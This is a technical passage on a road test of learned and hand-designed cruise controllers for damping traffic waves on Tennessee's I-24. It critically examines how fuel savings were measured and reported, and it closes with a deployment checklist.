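The final limits kept the speed setting between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second. A further rule kept every setting between 20 and 73 mph.

The 20 mph lower limit restricts what the policy can do in heavy congestion. If traffic averages 10 mph, the policy still has to set the speed to at least 20 mph, so the car will mostly follow its leader's stops and starts at the chosen gap. The policy can do more at the edges of a jam, or in waves whose average speed is above 20 mph.

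The network controlled the Nissan through the car's own cruise control, which still reacted to the car ahead. On the Toyotas, the researchers commanded acceleration directly. This gave them finer control but bypassed acceleration commands from the car's own systems, including safety systems, so they had to add their own protection against rear-end collisions.

Every car had a driver, who steered and could take over at any time. The consortium received 702 responses to its call for drivers, cleared 308 people and trained 170, so that up to 100 could be on the road at once. The limits on the speed setting came partly from the drivers' complaints about comfort.

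#### Measuring the traffic from the roadside

A camera system called I-24 MOTION recorded the traffic. *I-24 MOTION* (2023) describes it as a measuring instrument and a testbed for experiments on an open road. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), the Tennessee Department of Transportation and Vanderbilt University completed it only a month before the test. The system's 276 cameras cover 4.2 miles, and software turns the video into a position and speed for every vehicle.

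The system recorded about 600,000 trajectories each morning, but they lasted only 18 seconds and covered 311 m on average. Bridges and the joins between cameras break one trip into many pieces. Together, the pieces cover the same distance as about 28,000 trips over the full 4.2 miles. The breaks make it hard to follow one driver through a wave and calculate the fuel used on the whole trip.

The cameras cannot measure fuel use either, so Jang and colleagues estimated it from each vehicle's type, speed, acceleration and the slope of the road. Their models average over many makes and leave out sudden changes at gear shifts. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) compares energy models with measurements from cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place. Such a comparison can check the models, but errors in the accelerations estimated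 from video would still affect the fuel estimates.

### Did the learned cars save fuel?

The test can't directly measure the learned cars' effect on traffic, because nobody knows how the same traffic would have moved without them. Jang and colleagues therefore looked at how traffic changed with distance behind the learned cars. Using data from Wednesday to Friday between 7 and 9 a.m., they found the nearest learned car ahead of each vehicle that had its controller switched on, and grouped the vehicles by their distance to that car in steps of 50 m.

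Average speed, variation in speed and estimated fuel use were all lower close behind a learned car than further back. In Friday's slower traffic, a combined measure of the spread of speeds and accelerations was 10.2 within 300 m behind the car and 14.4 between 300 and 600 m. Wave smoothing should produce this pattern, but other explanations are possible.

Jang and colleagues report instantaneous fuel consumption (fuel per second), which can make slower cars look more efficient than they are. A car that burns 0.60 ml a second at 12 m/s uses 50 ml per kilometre. One that burns 0.55 ml a second at 11 m/s also uses 50 ml per kilometre, although its consumption per second is 8% lower. Vehicles near the learned cars drove more slowly, so part of their apparent saving may only reflect their lower speed.

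The learned cars also bunch up where traffic is slow, so a vehicle close behind one is more likely to be in congestion. The analysis includes only cars whose controllers were on, and cruise control can switch itself off after a sharp cut-in or very hard braking ahead, so the data would tend to come from calmer moments. The data also combine days on which the speed planner worked with a day on which it often did not.

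Jang and colleagues consider comparisons between days unreliable because traffic varies a lot. But they compare Friday with Tuesday, which they count as having no learned cars, and find that speeds and accelerations covered a smaller range on Friday. Tuesday had bad weather, though, and their schedule lists eight learned cars for that day. They also describe Friday's speeds as less variable in the text, but mention a higher standard deviation in the caption to Friday's histogram.

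#### The figure of 15 to 20%

For the road test, Jang and colleagues' article plots estimated fuel use against distance from a learned car but doesn't give a percentage saved. Its percentages come from simulation, including a 9% gain in miles per gallon for congested traffic based on I-24 recordings. Accounts of the test have quoted energy savings of 15 to 20% around the controlled cars. That range is close to the simulated result for stop-and-go waves, but the article doesn't report it as a road measurement.

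Even a reliable figure for vehicles near the learned cars would not apply to the whole motorway. The learned cars account for about 1% of the recorded data, compared with 4% in the simulations. Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary and warn that further analysis could change them.

#### What a stronger test would need

The simplest improvement would be to choose at random which mornings the controllers run. The number of mornings needed depends on how much traffic varies. Suppose average fuel use per kilometre has a day-to-day standard deviation of 5%, and the learned cars save 3%. The researchers would need about 44 mornings with the controllers on and 44 with them off to have an 80% chance of detecting the saving. With only five mornings and changing software, they could detect only a very large effect.

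Switching the controllers on and off in random order within each morning would remove much of the variation between days. Each period would have to be long enough for waves from the previous one to leave the road. During the off periods, the same cars should stay in traffic with ordinary drivers or cruise control, so that the comparison isolates the policy. Measuring fuel use directly in a sample of the cars behind them would show whether the estimates from video are accurate.

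### One hand-designed car in the same traffic

The clearest picture of a wave fading during the test comes from a car that did not use a learned policy. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, drove one Toyota through the Wednesday rush hour. Its controller calculates three accelerations and uses the lowest:

a = min(a_safe, a_target, a_anticipate)

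The first keeps the car slow enough to stop if the leader brakes as hard as possible. The second brings the car's speed closer to the traffic's average. The third responds to changes in the leader's speed as gently as safety allows.

Hayat and colleagues compared the variance of vehicle speeds ahead of and behind the Toyota as it met one traffic wave. The table uses all vehicles up to 1,400 m ahead of the Toyota as the baseline. Each column covers all vehicles from the Toyota back to the distance shown.

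| Distance behind the car | 200 m | 400 m | 600 m | 800 m | 1,000 m | 1,200 m | 1,400 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in speed variance | −58% | −52% | −52% | −41% | −22% | −11% | +5% |

The variance roughly halved over the first 600 m behind the car, then the waves grew back. The article's introduction reports the halving over 1.4 km, but the table shows that the benefit was gone by that distance.

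The distance over which a learned car smooths traffic affects how many learned cars are needed. At 40 vehicles per kilometre in each lane, a 600 m stretch of lane contains 24 vehicles. About three quarters of the traffic is therefore within reach of a controlled vehicle if 3% of vehicles are controlled, and about a quarter if 1% are. Hayat and colleagues expected a share of 1% to 3% in the test, so much of the traffic was probably beyond the reach of any controlled vehicle.

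This result is limited to one car and one wave, and waves can weaken without help. The researchers compared the trajectories with those in another lane, where the wave continued, but only by eye. More than 80 Nissans running learned controllers were also on the road that morning. When the Toyota's controller switched itself off in slow traffic, the driver sometimes followed its commands by hand as a researcher read them from a screen.

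During the drive, the radar also sometimes lost the car ahead on hills and bends, a fault that a simulation with perfect sensors would miss. If the controller treated this as an empty road, it would speed up towards a car it could not detect. If it kept using the last measured speed, it might drive too slowly, fall further behind and stay out of radar range. Hayat and colleagues made it store the last gap and gradually increase the stored value, so that the car would catch up slowly.

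### Learned speed limits on the same motorway

*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes learned policies that influence traffic on I-24 through road signs, by setting variable speed limits. A sign reaches every driver who passes it, while a learned car directly affects mainly those behind it. But drivers can ignore a sign that tells them to slow down, and the sign stays in one place. Stern and colleagues give a 5% increase in road capacity as an example of success with conventional variable limits.

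The safety problem is different too. A bad command to a car can cause a collision within seconds, so cruise control or a driver has to intervene. With speed limits, the danger is more that many drivers will be confused at once, for instance if one sign shows 70 mph and the next shows 30 mph. The deployment paper cites research on invalid action masking, which removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. For speed limits, these could include illegal values and sudden drops between neighbouring signs.

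A policy trained among perfectly obedient drivers may fail among real ones, as with systems that advise drivers what speed to hold. The few drivers who obey the signs could also end up in much faster traffic.

### A deployment checklist

The faults in these tests suggest what to settle before a learned car enters traffic.

1. List what each car model can measure and which commands it accepts, and train the policy with only those. The learned Nissans had to do without the distance to the car ahead, and the software had to estimate acceleration from recent speeds.
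2. Measure how long the car takes to respond and how accurately it follows commands. Put those delays and errors into the simulator, and vary the car's mass, tyre grip and engine response.
3. Keep the car's own collision protection active where possible. If the controller bypasses it, test the replacement separately. Set limits on every command, including the value the car receives when it is standing still.
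4. Decide what the car does when radar, GPS, the mobile connection or the speed planner fails. Cut off each one on purpose, first in simulation and then on a closed track.
5. Train drivers to take over, and tell them when the controller may switch itself off. In early road tests, put a second person in the car to watch the software.
6. Run the grid of changed driver models before leaving the simulator. Then check that the software in the car gives the same outputs as the trained network for the same inputs. Continue with one car, a few cars and finally the fleet, and correct the faults found at each stage before adding more cars.
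7. Record every observation, command and actual response with a common clock. The log should also show the software version, whether the controller was on, who was controlling the car and when outside data were missing.
8. Choose the comparison before the test begins. Randomise when the controllers run, report fuel per kilometre along with speed and throughput, and include the periods when part of the system failed.
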